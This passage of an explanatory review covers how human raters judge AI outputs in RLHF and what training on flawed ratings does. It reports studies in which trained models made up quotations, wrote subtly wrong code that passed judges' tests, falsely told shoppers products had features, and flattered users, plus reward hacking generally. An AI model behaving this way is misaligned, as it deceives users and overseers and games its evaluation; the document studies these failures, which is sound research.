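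The table gives the share of choices that agreed with the target model. The display experiment had about 40 people per group, and the other experiments had nine or ten.

| Intervention | Target model | Control group | Influenced group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the figure | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training, same game | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
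| | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| New question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| New question, game with chance events | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% |

Every attempt to move people towards partial return had a statistically significant effect. Displaying regret and teaching it in the same game also worked, but teaching it before a new game and asking about decision-making did not. People taught regret before the new game found it harder to concentrate than those taught partial return. They may also have had less room to improve, since the control groups already agreed with regret more often than with partial return.

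People didn't always agree with what they had learned. Those taught that the better path is the one with the higher score so far averaged 4.2 on a scale from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"). Those taught to look at the highest final score still possible averaged 6.3.

Changing people's choices didn't always produce a better-behaved system either. People trained on partial return in the original game followed it closely, but the systems that learned from their choices often drove badly, probably because choices based on partial return can't be used to determine the constant. Performance improved when the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons between clips that ended early at the destination and clips that did not.

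### The experiment with chance events

Chance played no part in the original study or in most of these experiments. The exception is the last one in the table, in which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added tunnels to the map. A van that entered one tunnel came out of another at random. Entering was a good decision when the van was far from its destination, because it might come out much closer. It was a mistake when the van was already nearby, though it could still turn out well. Change in expected return and regret now made different predictions, so the experiment could separate results from decisions.

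In the control group, which answered the neutral question, 67.8% of choices agreed with change in expected return and 65.9% with regret. The difference is small, the group had only ten people, and the two models presumably predicted the same choice for many of the pairs, so the experiment doesn't show whether raters reward lucky mistakes in a game like this. The studies of heart surgery and gambling, in which hundreds of people judged identical decisions with different outcomes, are much better evidence that results sway people.

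Asking raters which path reflected better decision-making did not increase their agreement with regret. Agreement was 61.2% in that group, lower than in the control group, though the difference was not significant. Similarly, Baron and Hershey's students still responded to results after being reminded to grade the thinking behind a decision.

The researchers asked a third group "Which path do you prefer to start with?", intending to draw attention to where the van ended up. Agreement with change in expected return rose only slightly, from 67.8% to 69.4%. But on the prediction-loss measure, this group's choices fit *regret* significantly better than the control group's did. Perhaps "to start with" made people imagine choosing a route before they knew how it would end. The finding needs repeating before anyone designs a rating form around it, because the researchers weren't looking for it and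 the test treats each person's many choices as independent evidence.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest collecting both kinds of judgement on purpose. A rater who judges results can tell the developer that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and one who judges decisions can say that buying the ticket was a mistake. The developer can use both if they know whether each rater was judging results or decisions.

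### Raters' beliefs and their attitude to risk

Regret compares an action with the best one available, assuming the system will decide perfectly from then on. Because real systems don't decide perfectly, *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) replaces the perfect decision-maker in the formula with the system as the rater imagines it.

Suppose one clip ends with a robot at the start of a narrow cliff road, and another ends with it on a longer valley road. A robot that steers perfectly would earn 45 points on the cliff road and 40 on the valley road, so a rater who imagines such a robot prefers the first clip. Another rater thinks this robot has a one in four chance of falling off the cliff and losing 50 points instead. For that rater, the cliff road is worth 21.25 points on average, and the valley road is clearly better. Both raters want the same thing and have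 seen the same clips, but they disagree about how well the robot steers. If it is clumsy, the optimistic rater's choices will train it to take a road it can't handle.

The paper supports this with a human study, which found that people's beliefs about what a system can do influence their preferences. It considers a rater's beliefs ideal if they lead to the best-performing system after training. Telling raters what a system can and can't do would be an easy way to bring their beliefs closer to that ideal.

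Marklund and Van Roy (2024) are more optimistic in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*. In their model, raters also use their own beliefs to fill in what happens after a clip ends, but the system can still work out what the raters want, whatever those beliefs are. The developer can then use that goal to train the robot for the roads it can manage. But this only works if the developer uses a preference model that accounts for raters' beliefs, and partial return does not.

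All of these models also assume that people judge risky choices by their average outcome. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, point out that people give extra weight to losses and to rare disasters. In a standard set of estimates they use, a loss counts 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. Many people would therefore turn down an even gamble that wins 15 or loses 10, although it is worth taking on average. A developer who assumes that raters go by averages would conclude that losing 10 must matter more to them than winning 15, and would train a system to avoid that loss too strongly.

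Tung and colleagues simulated a robot moving among pedestrians, where collisions were rare but serious. When the simulated raters were sensitive to risk, a learner that accounted for this chose better actions than one that assumed they judged by average outcomes. The second, simpler learner did better when its assumption was correct. The researchers have not yet tested the idea on people. Sensitivity to risk also complicates the tunnel experiment, since a rater who rejects a tunnel trip may simply dislike taking risks.

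### Single answers and long tasks

Chatbot developers have mostly been able to ignore the choice between preference models. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) explain why in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*. When a rater compares two answers to one prompt, each answer is a "clip" with a single step. If raters judge by partial return, the reward model's score estimates the answer's reward. If they judge by regret, it estimates how little the answer gives up compared with the best one. Either way, training steers the chatbot toward the highest-scoring answer, as though the conversation ended there, so the code and the resulting chatbot are the same. Luck also has little effect on the ratings, because nobody has acted on the answer yet.

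*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that raters' preferences are more naturally interpreted as regret, because raters compare an answer with better ones they can imagine. This seems plausible for an expert, but a rater who doesn't know what a good answer would look like has no such comparison to make and probably relies on a shortcut such as length.

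The models give different results when a system takes many steps and the developer adds up the scores. Suppose a coding agent spends its first ten minutes reading the existing program. Its partial return is low because it has produced nothing yet, but its regret is zero if reading first was the right thing to do. A rater who sees only those ten minutes could reasonably judge them by either measure, so the developer needs to know which one the rater used.

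Mistaking regret for reward can also make a system stop too early or not at all. Under regret, the best action at every step should score zero and every mistake should score less, so an agent that maximizes the total of these scores still behaves perfectly. But only the differences between scores can be inferred from paired choices, so training may put the best action at +1 or −1 instead. This makes no difference for a single answer. Over a long task, however, an agent that collects +1 at every step gains by never finishing, and one that loses 1 at every step gains by finishing early, perhaps by giving up.

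Knox and colleagues (2023) checked this in 1,080 training runs on small grid games. They compared agents that added up the learned scores with agents that took the highest-scoring action at each step. Performance differed in 75 runs, and in 73 of those the better method was the one they had predicted from whether going in circles earned or lost points. They found that including clips that continue after the task has ended, with nothing more to gain or lose, partly fixes the problem by pulling the best action's score back towards zero. Overall, the mistake did less harm than they had expected, which may explain why training that assumes partial return has worked well even though that assumption describes people badly.

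### Feedback before and after the consequences

Raters who compare chatbot answers don't see the results of those answers, so at best they reward the results they predict. The answer itself can influence that prediction. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that training on immediate ratings therefore pushes a system to make people too optimistic.

The researchers studied a shopping chatbot. A customer needs, say, a television with 8K resolution, but can't see the products' features and has to ask the chatbot, which can see them. The researchers trained one version of the chatbot on ratings given straight after the conversation, and another on ratings given after a simulation had shown what the customer bought and whether it met their needs. In both cases another language model played the customer and gave the ratings.

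As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose while customers' actual benefit fell. In one example, the chatbot claimed two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The version trained with hindsight correctly said that none of the options had it.

Liang and colleagues then tested both chatbots on 200 people. Each participant talked to one chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again.

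| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

"Regretted" here means that the buyer chose to return the product. Actual benefit is −1 for a product that doesn't meet the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product. Before they knew the result, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, although one left them worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. For that chatbot, these initial ratings did not correlate significantly with the customer's actual benefit.

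This seems to support judging by results when the results reveal information that the chatbot had and the customers lacked. Whether a television has 8K resolution is settled before the conversation starts, so a customer who finds out afterwards learns whether the advice was honest, and luck plays very little part. With investment advice, however, a rater who sees that a recommended share has doubled learns something about the adviser but a lot about the market. Training on such ratings could reward reckless tips that happened to pay off.

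Simulation offers a way to avoid this problem. In Liang and colleagues' theory, the right measure is the customer's *average* benefit across the futures that are possible in the simulator. A rater who saw many simulated futures for each piece of advice, including how often it went badly and how badly, could judge the decision rather than one lucky or unlucky outcome. Showing one future per comparison is weaker, for the same reason that the tunnel with an 85% success rate wins the vote.

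The method can help even if the simulator is imperfect. As long as the simulator doesn't see the chatbot's answer, the chatbot can't gain by distorting the simulator's forecast. But a bad forecast still misleads the rater, and Liang and colleagues expect a simple simulation to struggle with long chains of events. Shopping is an easy case because the result arrives quickly and a computer can check it. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) notes that current training still collects quick judgements at the time of the conversation, even when the consequences of an answer, or the facts needed to judge it, emerge only after the user has acted on it.

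## The shortcuts raters use when they cannot check an answer

People who rated two shopping chatbots almost equally changed their minds once they learned whether the product they had bought met their needs. Most raters never get a chance to reconsider like this, and have to judge an answer without knowing whether it is accurate.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, print a chatbot's recipe for sloe gin that calls for "500g of sloes (prune plums)". Sloes are the fruit of the blackthorn, so a cook who followed the recipe might buy the wrong fruit. A rater who has never made sloe gin could still mark it as correct, as follows:

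1. The developer asks whether the recipe is accurate.
2. To find out, the rater would need to look up sloes, compare the quantities with those in other recipes and learn how long the fruit should steep.
3. There isn't time. Hosking and colleagues paid £0.60 for checking a pair of answers for errors, which at their typical hourly rate comes to less than three minutes.
4. The rater notices that the recipe gives exact quantities in a tidy list and never hesitates. Good recipes usually do the same, so the rater marks this one as accurate.
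5. The developer stores the mark as a judgement of accuracy.

Psychologists call this attribute substitution, and the rater may be unaware of doing it.

A rater's first impression of one quality can also affect how they judge another. Hosking and colleagues told raters to judge facts regardless of the request, and sometimes showed them an answer to a different question. The mismatch made these answers irrelevant but no less true, yet raters reported more factual errors in them.

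### Confidence

To test whether a confident tone hides mistakes, Hosking and colleagues had five language models summarise news articles, describe products and explain how to do things. Hidden instructions told the models to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" in some cases, and in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way" in others. One group of raters marked errors, while other groups scored overall quality and assertiveness. The researchers also checked a sample of the answers themselves. Leaving out refusals, the shares of answers with factual errors were:

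| Tone | Errors found by raters | Errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Raters found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked only about 50 to 60 answers per tone, so the assertive answers may not have been less accurate than the cautious ones. But raters clearly missed most of the errors in the assertive answers. The error rate they found there was less than a tenth of the researchers' rate, compared with more than half for cautious answers.

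Answers that scored higher for assertiveness also got higher marks for overall quality (correlation 0.68). This correlation is harder to interpret, because good answers may sound more assertive. Factual errors lowered the overall mark, but by much less than refusing to answer did.

If raters reward confidence, training on their ratings should make models sound more confident. Hosking and colleagues found some evidence of this. When raters judged the two models equally good, Llama 2 13B, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Command 52B, which was not trained in the same way. The researchers call this evidence preliminary because the models differ in many other ways.

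### Length and formatting

A later study, *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), measured other cues in a much larger sample of about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. It estimated how much each feature of an answer raised its odds of winning, after allowing for the answer's other measured features and for which model wrote it. If an answer had one standard deviation more bold text than the other, its odds of winning were 11% higher. The figure was 8% for length and 17% for variety of vocabulary. Lists made no detectable difference after allowing for the other features.

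These effects are small. In an otherwise even contest, 11% better odds raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 52.6%. The effects still matter for rankings, because some models consistently write in the favoured style. When the researchers adjusted for all the features together, 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places.

The votes alone can't show that the voters were making a mistake. A longer answer may be more complete, and bold text can make a good answer easier to use. Extra length was associated with 45% better odds of winning among shorter answers but only 6% among longer ones, which is roughly what one would expect if very short answers leave out things people need. When Zilinskas and colleagues fully adjusted the ranking for style, its correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure based on tests of ability, fell from 0.72 to 0.64. If style had been pure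 distraction, the adjustment should have raised the correlation, although this comparison is uncertain with only 38 models.

Bold text was associated with 16% better odds of winning when people voted after a single message, but only 3% better odds when they voted after several. Perhaps people who stay longer read more carefully, but people choose whether to continue, so those who stayed may have differed from the start.

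A better test changes an answer's style but not its content. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite answers to be longer, more list-like, heavier with jargon, more flattering or vaguer. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. On average, adding the feature made people slightly *less* likely to choose an answer. By contrast, in a set of ordinary training data, where content also varied, people had chosen the structured answer in 65.5% of the pairs where only one answer had a list or similar structure. In a smaller check reported in *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people preferred the formatted version in 57% of 60 verdicts, which is close to chance.

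Raters' apparent preference for lists and longer answers is probably due in large part to the content that tends to come with them. People may still be influenced by these cues, though. Someone comparing two versions of the same text can see that only the style has changed, but a rater comparing two different answers to an unfamiliar question can't separate style from content this way. Reward models trained on human choices rely on these cues more than people do.

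### Citations

Raters can treat the presence of a citation as a substitute for checking it. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected over 12,000 votes on chatbots that search the web, and answers with more citations won more often. For about 800 conversations, the researchers used a language model to check whether the cited pages supported the claims. Supporting and irrelevant citations were linked with winning almost equally, with coefficients of 0.29 and 0.27, where zero would mean no link. Users who opened the links would presumably have marked down the irrelevant citations, so many seem to have noticed only that a citation was there.

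Researchers judging scientific answers behave differently from the web users. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) examined 12,249 comparisons made by researchers who had access to the cited sources. An answer with one standard deviation more citations was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win. One that drew on a wider range of sources was 1.8 points more likely to win, and length had no significant effect. In a smaller set of 169 comparisons by people with or working towards PhDs, the effect of citations was in the same direction. These judges may have recognised padding because they knew the field or because they could read the sources. They also faced different questions from the web users, so the comparison can't show which of these made the difference.

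### Agreement with the rater

The evidence that raters reward agreement is mixed. In an experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people chose the more flattering answer only about half the time, while AI judges chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time.

But the raters in that experiment were not the people being flattered. The researchers generated questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques, and showed the answers to outside raters. A rater with no strong view on modern art has little reason to enjoy hearing that the questioner is right, so we can't infer much from the result about people who rate answers to their own questions.

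### Would the rater give the same answer again?

All these studies treat a rating as a judgement that the rater holds. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested this assumption with a trick from psychology called choice blindness. In the original version, experimenters asked people to choose between two photographs of faces, secretly switched the photographs, and asked them to explain their choice. Most people didn't notice the switch.

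Wu recruited 50 people online and asked each to compare 20 pairs of AI answers. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the answer the person had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it, and asked them to justify their choice. Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none. One person had chosen an answer that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. When the next page showed the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, the person praised it as "specific and accurate".

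It is tempting to read this as evidence that 91% of preferences are arbitrary, but the justifications suggest otherwise:

- In 34.5% of swaps, people gave reasons that fitted the answer they had originally chosen.
- In 21%, they gave reasons that fitted the answer in front of them.
- In 35.5%, they wrote something too vague to match to either, such as "Good response. I like it".
- In the remaining 9%, they reported the swap.

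Over a third of the time, people didn't object but apparently still remembered what they had liked about their choice. The page showed only one answer and no label, so they couldn't compare the two again. Some may have suspected a mistake but carried on. Wu also used language models to sort the justifications, with some manual checking. The experiment is good evidence that asking raters to explain their choices afterwards is a weak safeguard, but it doesn't show what they would have chosen if they had seen both answers again.

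Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, come closer to testing that by looking for people who had rated the same thing more than once. In PRISM, they found 44 cases where someone's two scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person gave a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a reply that declined to say whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because the reply can seem either balanced or evasive.

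The researchers picked those 44 cases for their inconsistency, so the cases can't show how common it is. PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot are, gives a better idea. It contains three pairs of requests that mean the same thing in different words. A person's two scores for a pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. These figures come from only three pairs, so they could easily be different for other topics.

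### Does removing inconsistent raters help?

Ghafouri and colleagues then found that the more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters scored requests as 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half did. They report that filtering out highly inconsistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on whether a request is harmful in 18.6% of cases.

In an analysis reported in an appendix, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and called a request harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the consistent half changed the verdict for 17 requests, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it for 11. If the 18.6% combines these two counts, dropping the inconsistent raters changes only about 11% of verdicts. That would still be a large effect for a choice that developers might regard as routine data cleaning.

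It isn't clear that the verdicts improve, either. The researchers measured inconsistency by comparing how much a person's scores vary within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary overall. But two requests about self-harm can differ greatly in how dangerous they are, and a rater who recognises the difference will look less consistent than one who gives every request on the theme a 95. The less consistent raters were also more permissive, so removing them may remove a point of view as well as noise.

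Raters can also disagree because their values differ. Coyne points out that agreement between raters is a reasonable sign of accuracy on questions of fact, but developers shouldn't expect it when raters represent the public.

A developer can check whether each person scores consistently to tell a real difference in values from noise. Suppose three people score how offensive a joke is, then score it again a week later and once more in slightly different words. Anna gives 80, 78 and 83, and Ben gives 20, 24 and 18. They disagree, but each has a stable view, and the developer has to decide how to weigh the two. Carla gives 80, 15 and 50. Averaging her scores with the others' would treat her as a moderate when she may have no opinion.

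Ghafouri and colleagues propose several checks along these lines:

- Repeat some items in a later session. Large swings suggest that the rater has no settled view.
- Reword some items without changing their meaning. If the score changes, the rater is probably responding to the wording.
- Show the same two answers in the opposite order, which reveals raters who choose by position.
- Ask raters what they take the question to mean. Anna may understand "helpful" as informative and Ben as comforting, in which case both will be perfectly consistent and the developer needs a clearer question.

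Some inconsistency is useful, because reward models learn how strong a preference is partly from how often raters change their choices. Consistent raters can also be wrong. A rater who always picks the more confident answer would pass the first three checks and still miss that answer's errors.

### What makes raters more accurate

One remedy is to ask about each quality separately. Coyne recommends this because different questions call for different raters and different ways of combining their answers. A developer could ask knowledgeable people about factual accuracy and take the majority view, but for offensiveness it may be better to ask a representative sample and record what share object. Separate questions also seem to change what raters pay attention to. When Hosking and colleagues had raters look for specific errors first, their overall marks followed those errors more closely. But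 separate questions don't remove the shortcuts, since the raters who missed so many errors in assertive answers were answering a separate question about facts.

More careful checking helps, though it is hard to separate the effect of expertise from that of time spent. Hosking and colleagues found far more errors than their raters did, but they presumably also spent longer on each answer.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested several other aids in experiments at Google DeepMind. Raters, who could search the web, judged whether sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's chatbot, were accurate. The researchers compared the raters' verdicts with labels from high-quality raters. They also built an AI checker that splits a sentence into claims, searches for evidence, quotes it, reasons about it and gives a verdict. They ran the checker 50 times on each sentence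 and measured its confidence as the share of runs that reached the most common verdict.

On the full set of 1,918 sentences, the results were:

| Who judged | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One unaided rater | 75.1% |
| Majority of unaided raters | 80.6% |
| AI checker | 87.7% |
| AI checker, with unaided raters judging the sentences it was unsure about | 89.3% |
| AI checker, with raters who saw its evidence judging those sentences | 91.3% |

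The checker was much more accurate than people overall, but on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority of unaided raters. This is why dividing the work between the checker and people did better than using either alone. The results in the last two rows probably look slightly better than they should. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off because it was among the best on these same sentences, and some of the raters who saw the evidence had taken part in earlier rounds, so practice may explain part of their advantage.

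### When help from an AI misleads

Jain and colleagues also tested what the checker should show people. They compared the accuracy of ten groups of raters on the 280 difficult sentences, giving nine groups different kinds of help and one group none. Only showing raters the search results and selected quotations, without the checker's reasoning or verdict, significantly improved accuracy. These raters were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for unaided raters. They did better than unaided raters when the checker's hidden verdict was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no worse when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%).

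Raters who saw everything except the confidence score were even more accurate when the checker was right, at 86%. But when it was wrong, they were significantly less accurate than people with no help, and warnings that it could be mistaken didn't prevent this. The gain and the loss roughly cancelled out. Raters had apparently started using fluent reasoning and a clear verdict as another shortcut.

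When the researchers showed people two arguments from the checker, one for each verdict, people no longer trusted it too much, but they didn't become more accurate. Jain and colleagues describe a similar limit for AI-written critiques. CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that points out flaws in other models' answers, outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than the AI alone.

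People can still follow an AI's wrong verdict when they have evidence available. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment with 208 participants, most of whom opened both supporting documents for every claim. Participants followed the AI's advice 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong. *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports that presenting evidence beside the AI's output can make people consult it much more than the usual links do.

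Practice changed which aids helped. When Jain and colleagues later went back to the same pool of raters, unaided individuals were right 82.7% of the time on the full set, up from 75.1%, although the better raters may have been more likely to return. On the difficult sentences, showing these raters the evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing them the checker's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than giving them no aid. A developer who chooses an aid for new raters should therefore test it again once those raters have gained experience.

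## What happens to a model trained on fallible ratings

When a rater accepts a recipe with the wrong fruit in it, the mistake also affects the model's later answers, because the rating is used in training. If raters regularly miss a certain kind of error, training can make that error more common.

### From quality to rating to score

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three measures of the same answer:

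- *True quality* is what the developer wants, such as a program that works. Experts without a time limit could establish it, but that costs too much to do for every answer.
- The *rating* is what a person decides in a few minutes.
- The *score* is the reward model's prediction of the rating.

Training on human ratings directly raises the scores a model's answers get, but it improves their quality only as far as quality and score rise together. At first they mostly do, because answers that look right are more likely to be right. But training also favours answers that score highly for reasons other than quality. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises and the quality doesn't.

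Some reward hacking is easy to spot, such as a summariser Wen and colleagues mention that exploited an automatic score by producing barely readable text, which any reader would reject. Reward hacking is harder to notice when the reward model learned its flaw from the raters, because the people who check the finished chatbot probably share that flaw.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how a slight lean among raters can grow during training. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief. In an idealised version of RLHF, the trained model's probability of giving an answer follows this rule:

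new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × S)

S is the answer's score, and β is how strongly training favours high scores over staying close to the starting model. The formula uses ∝ ("proportional to") instead of an equals sign because the probabilities still have to be scaled to add up to one.

Suppose a user states a false belief and the starting model agrees with it 20% of the time. Raters prefer the agreeing answer to a correction 55% of the time, which gives agreement a lead of 0.2 points. With this mild preference held fixed, the trained model agrees 65% of the time if β is 10 and 93% of the time if β is 20. If raters lean towards the correction instead, the same rule makes agreement rarer. A model that never agreed before training wouldn't start, because this kind of training amplifies existing behaviour.

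Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on factual questions to which they had added a wrong guess from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the guess and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with the reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a chatbot write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As they increased the number of answers to choose from, the one they kept was sycophantic more often on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher, and less often on the others. So stronger training would make the chatbot worse on a large minority of questions, even though the reward models scored corrections higher on most.

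### Judging a model before and after RLHF

Wen and colleagues used two tasks to test whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed every test for the problem (34 on average).

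The researchers trained two versions of the 7-billion-parameter reading model. One used a task-specific reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other used a general reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. For programming, there weren't enough human judgements to train a reward model, so the researchers first watched how people checked programs. People typically wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. Human verdicts correlated more strongly with this reward (0.59) than with true correctness (0.49), and almost as strongly as they did with each other (0.63).

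People then judged the models' answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing whether an answer came from before or after RLHF. For the reading task, the researchers used the freelancing site Upwork to hire 35 native English speakers, many of them teachers, writers or editors. These evaluators could see the passage and had three minutes per answer. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. When they gave a verdict with full confidence, they earned $9 if it was correct and $1 if it was wrong.

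RLHF barely changed how often the models were correct, but it greatly changed people's verdicts on their answers. The *false positive rate* in the table is the share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct, calculated only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| | Reading, task-specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
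| Change in answers people approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People judging the model trained with the task-specific reward were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than chance.

People made more errors after RLHF even though they put in at least as much effort. They used their full three minutes on the reading answers both before and after RLHF, and on programs they spent slightly longer after it (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The effect was widespread, with between 71% and 90% of judges making more errors after RLHF, depending on the set-up. Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness instead of the flawed rewards. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often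 when they were wrong.

### How the wrong answers persuaded people

The reading model made up evidence both before and after RLHF, but more convincingly afterwards. On a question about what redirecting funds to open-access journals could do, the trained model defended the wrong option with made-up quotations full of statistics about the British and Australian economies. A judge wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". Before RLHF, the model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which made the mistake obvious. Its arguments were more consistent after RLHF, with subtler flaws in their reasoning.

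Wrong programs from the starting model typically failed the first test that a judge wrote. After RLHF, wrong programs could pass all three to five of a judge's tests, even though the model had never seen those tests. In one case, only the trained model's program passed the judge's tests, although it passed just 26.8% of the full test set and the starting model's program passed 58.3%.

The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions. Judges who couldn't follow the code had to rely on their own tests, the kind of check the model had learned to pass. The programs also contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that judges looked for first. A detector that examined the model's internal activations did little better than guessing.

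### The missing stories

Wen and colleagues presented this as the result of a standard training procedure. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute that in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. When they ran the experiment's code, the trained reading model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They found that the code cut each story to about 480 tokens before showing it to the model during training. When they used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough to settle the questions, it rated 86% to 88% of them as insufficient. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the argument, without any of the story. The model in training usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognised it, so there was little to learn except persuasive writing.

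Chandna and colleagues then fixed the version with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched to a newer model that could read that much text, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original version it had fallen from about 52% to 50%.

The paper also tested the new model and prompts with the stories cut again. It defines reward hacking as accuracy falling while the score rises, and this no longer happened, though accuracy stayed close to chance. This result doesn't fit well with the paper's summary, which blames the reward hacking entirely on the missing text. The choice of model or the prompts must have mattered too, but they weren't tested separately. The model may also have become more persuasive while its accuracy stayed near chance, which only human judges could have shown.

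Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study. They also didn't re-run the task-specific version or the programming task, partly because each run took eight expensive processors about three days. In the programming task, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs. But Chandna and colleagues would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect.

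In a reply included in a longer version of the critique, the original researchers say the flaws in the reward models were deliberate, because real raters with limited time can't check a long article against every answer. They also say that they never told the models to deceive anyone or rewarded them for it, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts.

The point about raters is reasonable but incomplete. The human judges in the experiment had the passage and three minutes to search it, while the reward model did not have the passage. The point also doesn't explain why the model in training should be unable to read the story. Chandna and colleagues point out that the original paper didn't mention either limitation.

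The human measurements still stand, and they show that people accepted far more of the wrong answers after the model's training. A reward that can't detect false statements can therefore produce a model that is better at passing them off as true. The programming result also looks fairly solid, because its reward was based on observing how people check programs. But the reading result no longer shows what ordinary RLHF does by default, and its figures are a poor guide to the size of the effect in commercial systems. Chandna and colleagues don't doubt that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

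### When the model has the facts

A chatbot may also mislead people when it has the information it needs. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the kind of shopping chatbot that people had rated highly until they learned what they had bought. The chatbot could see product details, which the researchers varied to show that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, to show that it lacked the feature, or to leave this unclear. The table gives the share of conversations in which the chatbot claimed that the product had the feature.

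| What the chatbot could see | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| The details don't say | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After training, the chatbot usually said yes, whatever the facts were. When the researchers asked it about the same facts in multiple-choice questions, its answers suggested that it could still identify the facts about the products but had become less likely to report them.

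The missing-story problem doesn't apply here, because an honest answer was always available. But the model was small and its training ratings were simulated, so the experiment is better evidence of what an incentive to please can do than of how real raters behave.

The effect also appeared outside shopping. The researchers also tested the trained models on 2,400 scenarios covering 100 kinds of AI assistant. From these and the shopping tests, they concluded that RLHF significantly increased misleading language, including true statements that leave a false impression. In Liang and colleagues' earlier tests, a model trained only on shopping conversations also did slightly worse than the starting model on general measures of false statements, sycophancy and privacy.

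### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model too agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

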